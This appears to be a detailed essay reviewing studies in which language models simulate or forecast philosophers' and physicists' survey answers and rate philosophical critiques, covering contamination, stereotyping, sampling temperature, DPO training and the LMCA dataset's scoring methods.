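The simplest explanation for an excellent score on the PhilPapers questions is that the answers were in the model's training data. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* gives the raw counts for all 30 of the 2009 questions, with menus to filter them by type of respondent and area of specialisation. Econlib (2009), an economics site, published a post about the survey and the metasurvey within weeks. Skeptic Ink's *biggest ever survey of philosophers results* (2013) reproduced the counts, and Hicks listed the percentages in *What philosophers believe today*. A forum post, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, lists five AI systems' answers to questions from the 2020 survey, so a newer model may also have been trained on older models' stated views.

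Contamination is a worse problem for this test than for most AI tests. The whole 2009 answer key fits on a page, and people have copied it in several formats. A filter that removed exact copies from the training data would miss a sentence like "about four in ten philosophers are Platonists". Removing every paraphrase would mean discarding a good deal of philosophical writing, because authors mention the results in passing. New questions are also harder to produce than in mathematics, where a tester can work out the answer to a new problem, because testers would have to survey a few hundred specialists to get the answers.

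Individual philosophers' answers may also be in a model's training data. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) took the answers of 277 philosophers from public online profiles and asked models to reproduce them. The prompts included each person's university, areas of specialisation, and the place and year of their doctorate, which would often be enough to identify them. Shi and Haupt don't list contamination among the study's limitations.

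A model that keeps matching the respondents' percentages to a tenth of a point is reciting results it has memorized. Even someone who understood the profession perfectly, but hadn't seen the results, would miss by a point or so on most questions because of sampling error. Larger errors don't rule out memorization, because a model may remember the figures vaguely or round them.

Rewording the options is an easy way to test whether a model relies on the printed table. A tester could replace "Platonism or nominalism?" with a question about whether numbers would exist if nobody had ever thought of them. A model that relies on the table should do worse without the familiar labels. But philosophers might also answer the new wording differently, so a small drop in score is ambiguous unless some of them have answered the reworded question.

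The way to rule out recall of published results is to ask philosophers questions that have no published results, after the model's training data ends, and to test the model without web access. Repeating old questions in a new survey would not be enough, because the answers would have changed too little.

### Fashion and stereotypes

Even on new questions, where it can't rely on memory of the results, a model could do well by knowing which views are fashionable. Naturalism gets a respectful hearing in most analytic journals, while idealism usually doesn't, and a model could learn this from the tone of the literature without following a single argument. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), a model answered questions as a population of physicists and a population of philosophers of science. Its answers closely resembled those of the real populations, though the prompts gave little more than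 discipline and career stage. The paper notes that the prompts left out people's theoretical commitments and ways of arguing, which one would expect to matter. The result shows that a close match is possible without any information about which arguments the respondents accept. It doesn't show that the model ignored arguments, since it had presumably read many of them.

*ChronoCulture* (2026) tests models' knowledge of cultural change with pairs of prompts that are identical except for the date. A tester could do the same for philosophy by asking for philosophers' views in 2009 and in 2020 and checking whether the forecast changes in the right direction. But few of the real changes were much bigger than the sampling error, and the results for both years are online, so a model may have seen them in training.

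Newly written arguments are a better control because they have no reputation yet, which is one advantage of tests built on rated critiques, such as LMCA. However, raters may still favor a new argument partly because its conclusion is fashionable, and a model could predict that too.

Stereotypes about subfields are another shortcut. When Shi and Haupt had GPT-5.1 simulate philosophers, specialising in the philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with accepting the "biological view" of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism. The strongest correlation they report between any background trait and any view among real respondents to the 2020 survey is 0.29, though it was 0.57 in their own smaller sample. The model seems to have matched "biology" in the name of the specialty to "biological" in the name of the view. Rewording the option to say only "a person is an organism" would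 test this, since a weaker correlation would show that the model had relied on the label.

A model's reliance on stereotypes is harder to detect when the stereotypes are accurate. Among philosophers of religion who picked a side in 2009, only 21% were atheists, compared with 87% of everyone else. A model that assumed most philosophers of religion are theists would be right, but for a fairly shallow reason. Across all the questions, however, the average gap between specialists and non-specialists was 9.3 points, so a model that expects the specialists in every subfield to hold distinctive views will usually exaggerate the differences. Forecasts for specialist subgroups can expose this, provided that the groups are large enough (234 respondents listed metaphysics) and the questions are new, since the 2009 results for subgroups are as public as the totals.

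### A design that could separate the explanations

Memory, fashion and stereotypes can all help a model predict what philosophers already think. The most informative test would therefore score its predictions of how their opinions change when only the quality of an argument changes.

The testers would write new arguments in pairs. Both arguments in a pair would have the same conclusion, length and style, but one would contain a flaw, such as a key word that changes meaning halfway through. Each philosopher would read one version from each pair, chosen at random, and say whether the argument supports its conclusion. The model would forecast the distribution of answers for each version, and the testers would score both forecasts and the predicted difference between them. Because the conclusion is equally popular in both versions, forecasts based only on fashions and stereotypes would be about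 the same for both.

The same survey should include some old PhilPapers questions, reworded versions of them and new questions about familiar debates, and it should report results for the larger specialist groups. The testers would need to freeze the models, switch off web access and record every forecast before the first philosopher responds. They should also collect forecasts from philosophers to supply the human baseline that the 2020 survey lacks. Another useful baseline would be a simple statistical model that uses each respondent's field and age, and how often journals discuss each view, but not the arguments.

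If a model does well on the old questions and badly on the new ones, memory is the likely explanation. A model that accurately forecasts new questions about familiar debates but misses the differences within pairs has probably learned the profession's habits. One that gets the totals right but predicts too little disagreement within every subfield is relying on stereotypes. If a model predicts the differences within pairs better than the baselines do, across many topics, its success would be much harder to explain without some grasp of what makes an argument succeed, or at least of what philosophers think does.

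The main obstacle is the number of philosophers required. If as many took part as in 2020, about 890 would read each version, and the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points. A flaw that changed the minds of fewer than 5% of philosophers would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the testers would need to use dozens of pairs and choose flaws that a fair number of specialists can be expected to notice.

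## Language models forecasting philosophers' survey answers

Two studies compare language models' answers with surveys of philosophers in some detail. Both had models answer as particular people, one at a time, rather than directly estimate the percentage of respondents who would give each answer. Shi and Haupt simulated 277 philosophers and found that the simulated group disagreed much less than the real one. *Can Machines Philosophize?* simulated 535 physicists and philosophers of science and found that the simulated average answers were close to the real ones. These findings are compatible, because a simulated group can match the real group's average answers while disagreeing far less.

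### Simulating 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt took the philosophers' profiles from PhilPeople, a directory connected to PhilPapers. Nearly three-quarters of the philosophers were North American, compared with half of the respondents to the 2020 survey. The prompt listed each philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisations and up to eight areas of interest. Shi and Haupt then gave the model one of the survey's 100 questions with its options and had it take a stance, such as accepting physicalism or leaning against it. They coded reject as 0, lean against as 0.25, agnostic as 0.5, lean towards as 0.75 and accept as 1.

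The researchers tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and three small models that anyone can download. The seventh model was a copy of one of the small ones, Llama 3.1 8B, that they had trained further on philosophers' answers.

| Source | Answers recorded | Variance within a question | Strongest link between a background trait and a view | Match with human links between questions |
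|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real philosophers | 19% | 0.062 | 0.57 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 49% | 0.026 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 0.027 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 0.043 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.042 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 67% | 0.028 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 0.029 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63% | 0.028 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

The variance is the average squared distance between a group's answers and their mean. The real philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the models. The philosophers' variance of 0.062 corresponds to a typical distance of 0.25 from the mean, or one step on the five-point scale, while GPT-5.1's 0.026 corresponds to about two-thirds of a step. Claude's answers didn't vary at all on ten questions, and the original Llama model's didn't vary on seven, including Sleeping Beauty.

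Shi and Haupt also measured how far the simulated answers were from the real ones, using the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.114 on other minds, where the real philosophers were almost unanimous, to 0.485 on immortality. Politics, capital punishment and arguments for theism were also among the five questions with the largest errors. Shi and Haupt suggest that answers to such questions depend on personal convictions, which a professional profile doesn't reveal.

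Ignoring the profiles and predicting the average human answer for every philosopher would have been about as accurate as the models' forecasts. The averages that Shi and Haupt give for each field of philosophy imply a mean error of about 0.24 for the models across the 100 questions, while the real philosophers' answers were about 0.25 from their own average. On arguments for theism, the models' error was 0.45, compared with about 0.41 for this baseline. The baseline requires knowing the average answers, which the models had to infer. Still, the profiles seem to have done little to help the models distinguish one philosopher from another. Errors this large also suggest that the models weren't simply recalling these people's published answers.

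Individual models sometimes did much worse than the average. In the philosophy of religion, the original Llama model had an error of 0.69, while answering "agnostic" for everyone would give an error of at most 0.5. Claude's error in the same field was 0.19. These figures for whole fields are rough. For logic, the seven models' separate errors average 0.36, but the paper's ranking of fields gives 0.27.

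Real philosophers' answers to different questions are correlated. Physicalists, for example, tend to be atheists (a correlation of about 0.52) and naturalists (0.62). Shi and Haupt calculated the correlation for every pair of questions, both among the real philosophers and for each model, and checked whether the same pairs were strongly correlated in both. The best model scored 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shi and Haupt also looked for the main dimensions of disagreement in each group. The first dimension among the real philosophers mixed questions about logic, metaphysics and the mind, while GPT-4o's consisted mostly of questions about consciousness and the mind. They conclude that the models group questions by surface topic and rely on word associations instead of coherent philosophical reasoning.

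That conclusion goes further than the data allow, because the human correlations are so noisy that even a model that understood the profession perfectly would have scored well below 1. With 81% of the human answers missing, few philosophers had answered both questions in a given pair. If the gaps were scattered at random, the average pair would have only about ten philosophers in common (0.191² × 277), and a correlation based on ten people has a standard error of about 0.33. The overlap was probably bigger, since some people presumably answered far more questions than others, but even with 50 people in common the standard error would be 0.14.

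One remedy is to split the human respondents in half and see how well the halves match each other, which shows how high a score is possible. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, used such a check with surveys of the American public. They found that a high score on an overall measure of correlations could be easy to get. A program that chose each answer at random, independently of the person's other answers, scored about as well as the human halves did.

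Shi and Haupt's prompts may also have made a good match impossible. Each prompt contained one question and didn't include the model's answers to the others. A simulated philosopher who had just accepted naturalism couldn't take that into account when asked about God, as a real person could, so only the profile could link the two answers.

### Specialists as stereotypes

The models drew many extreme links between philosophers' specialisms and their views, the strongest being GPT-5.1's link of 0.93 between the philosophy of biology and the "biological view". GPT-4o linked the philosophy of religion to theism at 0.89, and Claude linked logic to logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, at 0.82. The strongest link that Shi and Haupt report from the full 2020 survey is 0.29, between specialising in metaphysics and "heavyweight" realism.

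The human maximum was probably higher than 0.29. In the same survey, according to Shi and Haupt, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, 60.8 percentage points more than among other philosophers. This gap would imply a correlation of about 0.33 if the specialists made up 5% of respondents, or about 0.43 if they made up 10%. The maximum of 0.57 in the sample of 277 is probably too high, because small groups often produce large correlations by chance. Comparing 0.93 with 0.29 therefore overstates how much the models exaggerated.

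Shi and Haupt are too generous about theism. They count GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.88 between theism and specializing in philosophy of religion as an accurate reflection of a real pattern. A correlation that high requires nearly all the specialists to be theists and nearly all other philosophers not to be. In the 2020 survey, 22% of the specialists didn't endorse theism and 17% of the other philosophers did. GPT-5.1 got the direction right but left out most of the exceptions.

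Specialists in ancient philosophy are another example. In the 2020 survey, they were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Among the simulated philosophers, the gap averaged 69 points, and all seven models produced a significant effect. Shi and Haupt also cite a gap of only 1.9 points among the 277 real philosophers, but they acknowledge that the specialist groups in these comparisons had fewer than five members. If one philosopher in a group of four changed her mind, the group's share would move by 25 points. The 11.4-point gap they found for the biological view among real philosophers of biology is equally unreliable. The full survey is much better evidence, and it shows no significant effect there.

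Shi and Haupt also ran about 9,000 significance tests per model on links between traits and views. Between 13% and 18% of the models' links were significant, compared with about 5% of the human ones, the rate expected from chance alone. But the models had supplied two to four times as many answers as the people, and a test with more data can detect weaker links. The average link was slightly stronger among the 277 real philosophers (0.099) than in any of the models (0.077 to 0.091), but sparse data make chance correlations larger, so this doesn't mean that the humans were more stereotyped.

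Shi and Haupt say in one version of their abstract that specialist effects partly drove the loss of diversity among the simulated philosophers, and in another that the two are associated. The more cautious wording is better, because the relevant specialists are a small minority on most questions. If they are 5% of the group, making them all agree removes only about 5% of the total variance, and some of that comes back if they now disagree with everyone else. Most of the missing disagreement must have been among philosophers who didn't specialise in the topic, so the models' stereotyping of specialists can't be the main explanation for the uniformity. Removing the specialisations from the prompts would show what difference they made.

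### How much of the uniformity comes from the method

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, at which a model always picks the likeliest word, to study the models' knowledge without random variation. This setting also removes disagreement among the simulated philosophers, even when the model's probabilities imply it. Suppose a model gives each of the 277 simulated philosophers a 59% chance of being a compatibilist, in line with the 2020 result. At temperature 0, all of them come out as compatibilists and the variance is zero. If the model chose at random according to its probabilities, about 59% of them would be compatibilists.

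Temperature 0 can create stereotypes in the same way. A model might give philosophers of biology a 55% chance of accepting the biological view and everyone else 45%, which is a modest and fairly sensible difference. But at temperature 0, every simulated philosopher of biology would accept the view and nobody else would, so the correlation would be 1. Neither the low variance nor the 0.93 therefore proves that the model's probabilities implied so little disagreement. A tester could find out by running each prompt many times at a higher temperature, or by reading the probabilities directly where they are available. Shi and Haupt list the effect of temperature as a topic for future work.

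Shi and Haupt's coding of the answers may have reduced the variance further. About half of GPT-5.1's entries and 64% of Claude's are missing, even though both models gave a valid reply to every prompt. Those valid replies don't fit Shi and Haupt's explanation that the gaps came from refusals and from replies their software couldn't interpret. A more likely explanation is that the analysis kept only one answer per question, although many questions have more than two. If it kept "consequentialism", a simulated philosopher who replied only that she accepted deontology would have a missing entry. The remaining entries would then come mostly from those who favoured consequentialism, so they would vary less. This would also explain why Claude showed no variance on why the universe's physical constants permit life, while its answer "design" to the same question had a correlation of 0.81 with specialising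 in the philosophy of religion. An answer that never varies can't correlate with anything, so the two figures must describe different options. The human data could have similar gaps, which makes it hard to say how far this distorts the comparison.

The missing human answers matter less for variance than for correlations. Small samples make estimates of variance less precise but don't systematically raise them. The greater risk is that the philosophers who answered a question were unrepresentative. Shi and Haupt believe that philosophers mostly answered questions in their own areas, and those with firm views may have been more willing to answer. This would have produced more outright acceptance and rejection, and so a higher variance, than if everyone had answered. The comparison would be fairer if each model's variance were calculated only for the questions that the corresponding philosopher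 had answered.

Research on the general public suggests that a higher temperature wouldn't solve the problem. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken the World Values Survey. They set the temperature to 1 and simulated each person 30 times, but the answers still varied too little. On a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"), the real respondents rated benefit fraud 2.51 on average. The 60,360 simulated answers averaged 1.00, so practically all of them must have been 1. The results were similar for theft, bribery and four other kinds of wrongdoing. Random sampling produces little disagreement when a model gives nearly all of its probability to one answer.

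Kumagae and Kaneko also left the models' temperature at its default setting. They treated each respondent as a list of 100 answers and measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated group covers the range of real people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse. On American data from the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. The program that chose every answer independently, in the same proportions as the real respondents, did better, scoring 1.16.

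That program had the advantage of using the real proportions. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' proportions question by question, all six models narrowly beat it, with scores of 1.13 to 1.15. Much of the models' error therefore came from wrong estimates of how many people give each answer, which is what a prediction test measures. Larger models and more reasoning before each answer also improved the scores in some cases, so a newer model might simulate philosophers better than GPT-5.1 did. But nothing Kumagae and Kaneko tried did as well as the 1.04 scored by a statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of questions.

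Temperature 0 probably explains some but not all of Shi and Haupt's result, and their published figures don't show how much. No one seems to have published a rerun of their experiment with newer models, although rerunning it at several temperatures would be fairly easy.

### Training a model on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt tried to improve the small Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply was a philosopher's actual answer, and the other was the same answer reversed, so that "accept" became "reject". They used 3,434 such pairs from 226 philosophers.

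The training brought the model's mix of strong and weak correlations between questions closer to the human one, reducing the divergence from 0.155 to 0.062. But it also reduced the variance of the model's answers from 0.042 to 0.028. After training, the model gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 questions, up from seven. One of these 15 was whether consciousness is identical to brain states, which had previously drawn varied answers. Answers to some other questions became more diverse, especially those about functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the role they play.

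The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because getting the mix right requires only about the right number of strong correlations, even if they connect the wrong questions. The score for connecting the right questions rose only from 0.064 to 0.083. Shi and Haupt also don't make clear whether the 226 philosophers who supplied the training data were among the 277 used for testing. If they were, part of the gain may come from training on the test answers.

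They offer several possible reasons for the loss of diversity, including too little data and the DPO method itself. The mathematics supports the second of these. For a preferred answer a and its reverse b, DPO minimises

−ln σ(β[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here π₀ is the probability the original model gave an answer, π is the probability after training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β limits how far training can move the model from the original, and Shi and Haupt set it to 0.1.

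Suppose 60% of the philosophers with a certain profile accept a view and 40% reject it, so "accept" is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs. The average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.6, which happens when the expression in square brackets equals ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4.05. This multiplies the odds of "accept" against "reject" by e⁴·⁰⁵, or roughly 58. A model that started at 50:50 would end up at about 98:2, even though its training data were split 60:40.

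Shi and Haupt's training was brief, so it probably stopped well short of that point, but it still pushes the model towards unanimity wherever there is a majority. Training the model to predict the answers themselves wouldn't have this effect. The usual method maximises the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the model would do best by giving 60:40.

### Simulated physicists and philosophers of science

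*Can Machines Philosophize?* covers only the debate over scientific realism, which is about whether successful science describes the world as it really is. It uses a survey by Henne and colleagues, published in 2024, in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist" and "Our best physical theories are true or approximately true", from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). The main experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model released before the survey was published.

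The prompts for simulated physicists gave each person's field, years in research, and whether the work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied, while the prompts for simulated philosophers gave each person's declared position in the realism debate. Telling a model that someone is a structural realist and then asking it how that person would answer questions about structural realism barely tests forecasting. Only the physicists' results show how well a model can predict someone's answers from professional background alone.

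For each statement, the study compared the real group's average rating with the simulated group's. The typical gap was 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers, and about two-thirds of the gaps in each group were smaller than 10 points. The real and simulated physicists' averages differed by 0.3 points on "Electrons exist" and by 24.6 on a statement that general relativity is a tool for making predictions, not a revelation of an underlying order. The model also reproduced the finding that physicists are more inclined to realism than philosophers of science, but it roughly halved the difference, from 4.3 points to 2.3.

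*Can Machines Philosophize?* argues that the two populations closely resemble each other because the spread of the simulated ratings overlaps with the spread of the real ones. This argument is weak because when people disagree a lot, almost any average falls within their range, including that of a program that answers 50 to everything. The model's error should instead be compared with the uncertainty in the human average. If the physicists' ratings were spread evenly over the whole scale, the standard error of their average would be about 1.5 points. A gap of 8.4 points is several times larger, so the model was wrong about most statements, though not by much. The paper also gives no baseline, such as the error from answering 50 every time.

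Here too, the simulated ratings varied less than the real ones, with a standard deviation lower by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. Real people's ratings were either spread across the scale or bunched near one end, whereas the simulated ratings formed a bell shape. Temperature 0 can't explain the narrower spread, at least for the philosophers, because those who shared a position received different simulated ratings, even though the example prompt contains nothing about the person except that position. *Can Machines Philosophize?* takes these differences as a sign that the model was sensitive to more than the declared position, but if the prompts were identical, the differences can only have come from random sampling.

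The simulated people also scored higher than the real ones on coherence, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers. To measure coherence, the study took each person's ratings of 14 realist and 8 anti-realist statements and reversed the anti-realist ratings, so that a consistent realist would have high numbers throughout and a consistent anti-realist low ones. The score is 50 minus the standard deviation of these numbers, with a maximum of 50. But cautious ratings near the middle of the scale can score as high as a well-worked-out position, and somebody with no view who rates every statement 50 gets the maximum. The paper therefore has little support for its suggestion, which it calls provocative, that machines may be better philosophers than humans.

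Newer models did not do noticeably better. The gap for physicists was 8.6 points with GPT-4 and 8.5 with GPT-5-nano. This suggests that the remaining error comes more from what the prompts leave out than from the age of the model. However, GPT-5-nano is a small model, so the result doesn't show that progress has stopped. A different survey about realism gave a similar gap of 7.2 points.

The two studies reach such different overall verdicts mainly because one emphasises how close the group averages are, while the other emphasises how much the members of the group disagree and about what. Their results agree where they measure the same thing. Both found too little variation, and *Can Machines Philosophize?* concedes that the resemblance between individuals and their simulated counterparts can be limited.

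The two studies seem to conflict over whether the simulated philosophers' views fit together, since one found unusual coherence and the other a poor match with human patterns. This is partly because coherence within one debate is much easier than reproducing the links among a hundred questions across philosophy. GPT-3.5-turbo also rated all 30 statements in one reply, so it could keep its later ratings in line with its earlier ones, while Shi and Haupt gave their models one question at a time. Lam and colleagues compared the two formats directly and found little difference in average answers, which were off by 0.37 standard deviations when the model answered everything at once and by 0.40 when it took the questions in separate batches.

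### Asking for the totals directly

Neither study has a model state what percentage of philosophers hold each view, which is the main form of the prediction test. *Can Machines Philosophize?* comes closer, but an average rating of 50 could mean that everyone is undecided or that half the group is certain of one side and half is certain of the other. Both studies also differ from David Freeborn's exercise, which gave models the 2020 survey to learn their own answers and is described in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*

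A model can directly estimate that, say, 59% of philosophers are compatibilists, instead of simulating hundreds of people to get the percentage. Temperature 0 does no harm with this method, which Grief-Albert and colleagues used for Americans' economic opinions. Forecasting the whole 2020 survey this way would take 100 prompts, whereas simulating 277 philosophers takes 27,700.

Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, asked language models about the collective view of political experts. In early 2025, the US government's Department of Government Efficiency organised mass layoffs at federal agencies, and researchers wanted to know whether it had targeted agencies that people saw as liberal. Experts questioned afterwards would already know which agencies had been affected, so Wu used three models released before the layoffs began.

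Wu gave the models all 7,503 possible pairs from a list of 123 agencies and asked three times for each pair which agency is perceived to be more liberal. Wu then used a standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, to give each agency a score. The difference between two agencies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that the language model picks the first over the second. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with ratings based on a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. Wu stresses that the aim was to recover a shared perception, not to simulate individual experts.

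This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask about philosophers as a group. Wu points out that experts usually know only some of the agencies well, while a model has read about every one. Philosophers had a similar difficulty in the metasurvey, and pooling their guesses helped. A model that has read the whole literature might do some of that pooling on its own.

But the task was easier than forecasting a survey of philosophers. The Environmental Protection Agency is well known in American politics for being more liberal than the immigration authorities, and the executives' ratings had been public for years. A high correlation also requires only that the agencies' order and relative spacing be roughly right. A forecaster who overestimated philosophers' support for every view by 20 points would still get a perfect correlation.

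Wu's scale also doesn't measure how much the experts disagreed about a given agency, and in philosophy that disagreement is what the model has to predict. A tester could use the same method to rank philosophical positions by asking the model which of two views more philosophers hold. The gaps between scores would depend on how consistently the model picked one view over the other, so a view with 60% support could score far above one with 55%. To turn the scores into percentages, the tester would have to calibrate them on old PhilPapers questions and check the result on questions with no published answers.

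## Language models forecasting how specialists rate an argument

The LMCA dataset tests models on individual arguments instead of survey results. Each entry contains a position (which can be a single claim or a whole blog post), a critique of it, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique.

In the 2025 draft, the testers use a standard prompt to ask the model how good the critique is. The prompt doesn't mention the human raters, so the model has no instruction to guess what anyone else thinks. The model's answer works as a forecast only because the testers compare it with the experts' ratings.

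### Why experts might agree about arguments

Cooper and colleagues point out that people on both sides of a philosophical debate often consider the same arguments important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is decent evidence that philosophers agree about which arguments matter, but weaker evidence that they agree about which ones succeed. For example, a sceptic about the external world and her opponent will both teach the sceptical argument but disagree about whether it works. LMCA's raters also have to judge whether an argument works.

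The team's own ratings are more useful evidence. When several raters compared their judgements of about 50 critiques, they largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. This is only one case, and Cooper and colleagues claim only that rating arguments makes the results much less subjective.

Some of the raters' disagreements came from missing context. One position in LMCA is that selecting an embryo to have a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find this view intuitive, so the critique looks fairly strong, but the view also has very counterintuitive implications. The raters didn't always agree on how much such implications should count against a critique. If the position had discussed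 these implications, it would have been clearer how much credit the critique deserved.

### The seven ratings

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Two of these are centrality, which is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength, which is how far the critique refutes those claims. The rubric defines both by how much confidence a reader should lose. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z, which follows from either one, is 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so an attack on X has a centrality of about one third. If the critique only gives good reason to halve one's confidence in X, its strength is 0.5, and the probability of Z falls by a sixth.

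Multiplying strength by centrality gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. The team scores raters and models on this product because the split between the two numbers is often arbitrary. For example, one position in favor of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, rests partly on the claim that it lets them vote honestly instead of tactically. One critique is that they still have to think tactically. Emery Cooper rated its centrality 0.50 and its strength 0.67, while another rater gave 0.34 and 0.94. Their strength ratings differed by 0.27, but the products were almost the same (0.335 and 0.320), and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall.

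Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. A critique that makes only irrelevant points can be entirely correct and still useless. Clarity is how well a careful reader can tell what the critique means. Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing, and "single issue" measures whether the critique sticks to one objection. To get the overall rating, the rater multiplies strength by centrality, then adjusts the result for insight, clarity, errors and padding. An overall rating of 0.5 means that the critique raises a significant problem with no extremely obvious reply, or refutes the position but has other serious faults.

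Only arguments about the issue itself count towards a critique's strength. If a position defends dualism, the view that the mind is not purely physical, a critique that only reports that most philosophers reject dualism gets a strength of zero. The expert raters are therefore supposed to ignore the kind of fact that the PhilPapers surveys record. But they still consider other people's opinions when a critique describes an imaginary case and claims that a certain reaction to it is intuitive. They judge that claim partly by their own reaction and partly by predicting how the average person would react.

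### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in LMCA is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises, or an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. It follows from the premises, neither of which looks like a moral claim.

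One critique, that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes contains an "ought", is mistaken because the premise only reports a belief. Somebody who thinks that nobody ever ought to do anything could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Another critique is of the premise that all her beliefs are true. For the argument to work, this premise has to imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is".

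Three people rated both critiques, and the draft also prints the reply that Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave about the bad one:

| Dimension | Critique of the belief premise: experts | Critique of the belief premise: Opus 4 | Critique of the truth premise: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
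| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Opus 4 noted that the premise describes a belief, which should have been enough to reach the right verdict. It then decided that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content" and called this a well-known fallacy. This was among its largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how models fail, because it reached a wrong verdict after little reasoning. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

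Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a model can't tell them apart from the unpopularity of such derivations. It has to identify which premise supplies the moral content. However, the good critique is about three times as long as the bad one, so a model that rated longer critiques higher would also rank them correctly.

### Turning ratings into a score

The main measure in the 2025 draft is the weighted pairwise ranking error. For every two critiques of the same position, the testers check whether the model's overall ratings put them in the same order as the expert's. The error is zero for the right order, the difference between the expert's two ratings for the wrong order, and half that difference for a tie. The testers average these errors over all the pairs for each position and then over the positions, so a lower score is better.

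Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The model reverses the order of the first two, so it gets a penalty equal to the gap between the expert's ratings, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It orders the other two pairs correctly. Its error is the average penalty over the three pairs, 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

The team's current leaderboard uses a different measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and republishes the results, describes the LMCA score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. If x stands for the experts' ratings, y for the model's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the correlation is

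r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

In the example, both sets of ratings average 0.5. The expert's ratings differ from that average by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the model's by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The top of the fraction is 0.04 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.16 and the bottom is √(0.32 × 0.14) ≈ 0.21, so the correlation is 0.76 and the score is 76.

The ranking error compares only critiques of the same position, so it isolates the ability to tell a good objection from a bad one. It can't use positions that have only one critique, though, and there were many of those in 2025. The correlation uses every critique, but a model can do better on it just from differences between positions, for instance by giving low ratings on topics where most critiques are weak.

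Neither measure penalises a model for being too generous. If the model in the example had rated the critiques 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, its ranking error would be zero and its correlation 0.94, even though it would have rated a nearly worthless critique 0.70. The team allows this because the average critique in the 2025 draft has an overall rating of a little over 0.3, and they don't want to reward a model just for matching that average. On mean squared error, which does penalise generosity, only a few leading models do better than giving every critique the average rating.

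Cooper and colleagues also measure absolute errors, using a custom loss that takes a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings. The overall rating usually gets half the weight, and the product of strength and centrality gets a fifth. They use the same loss to compare the human raters with one another.

### How the models scored

The 2025 draft covers 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The team adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

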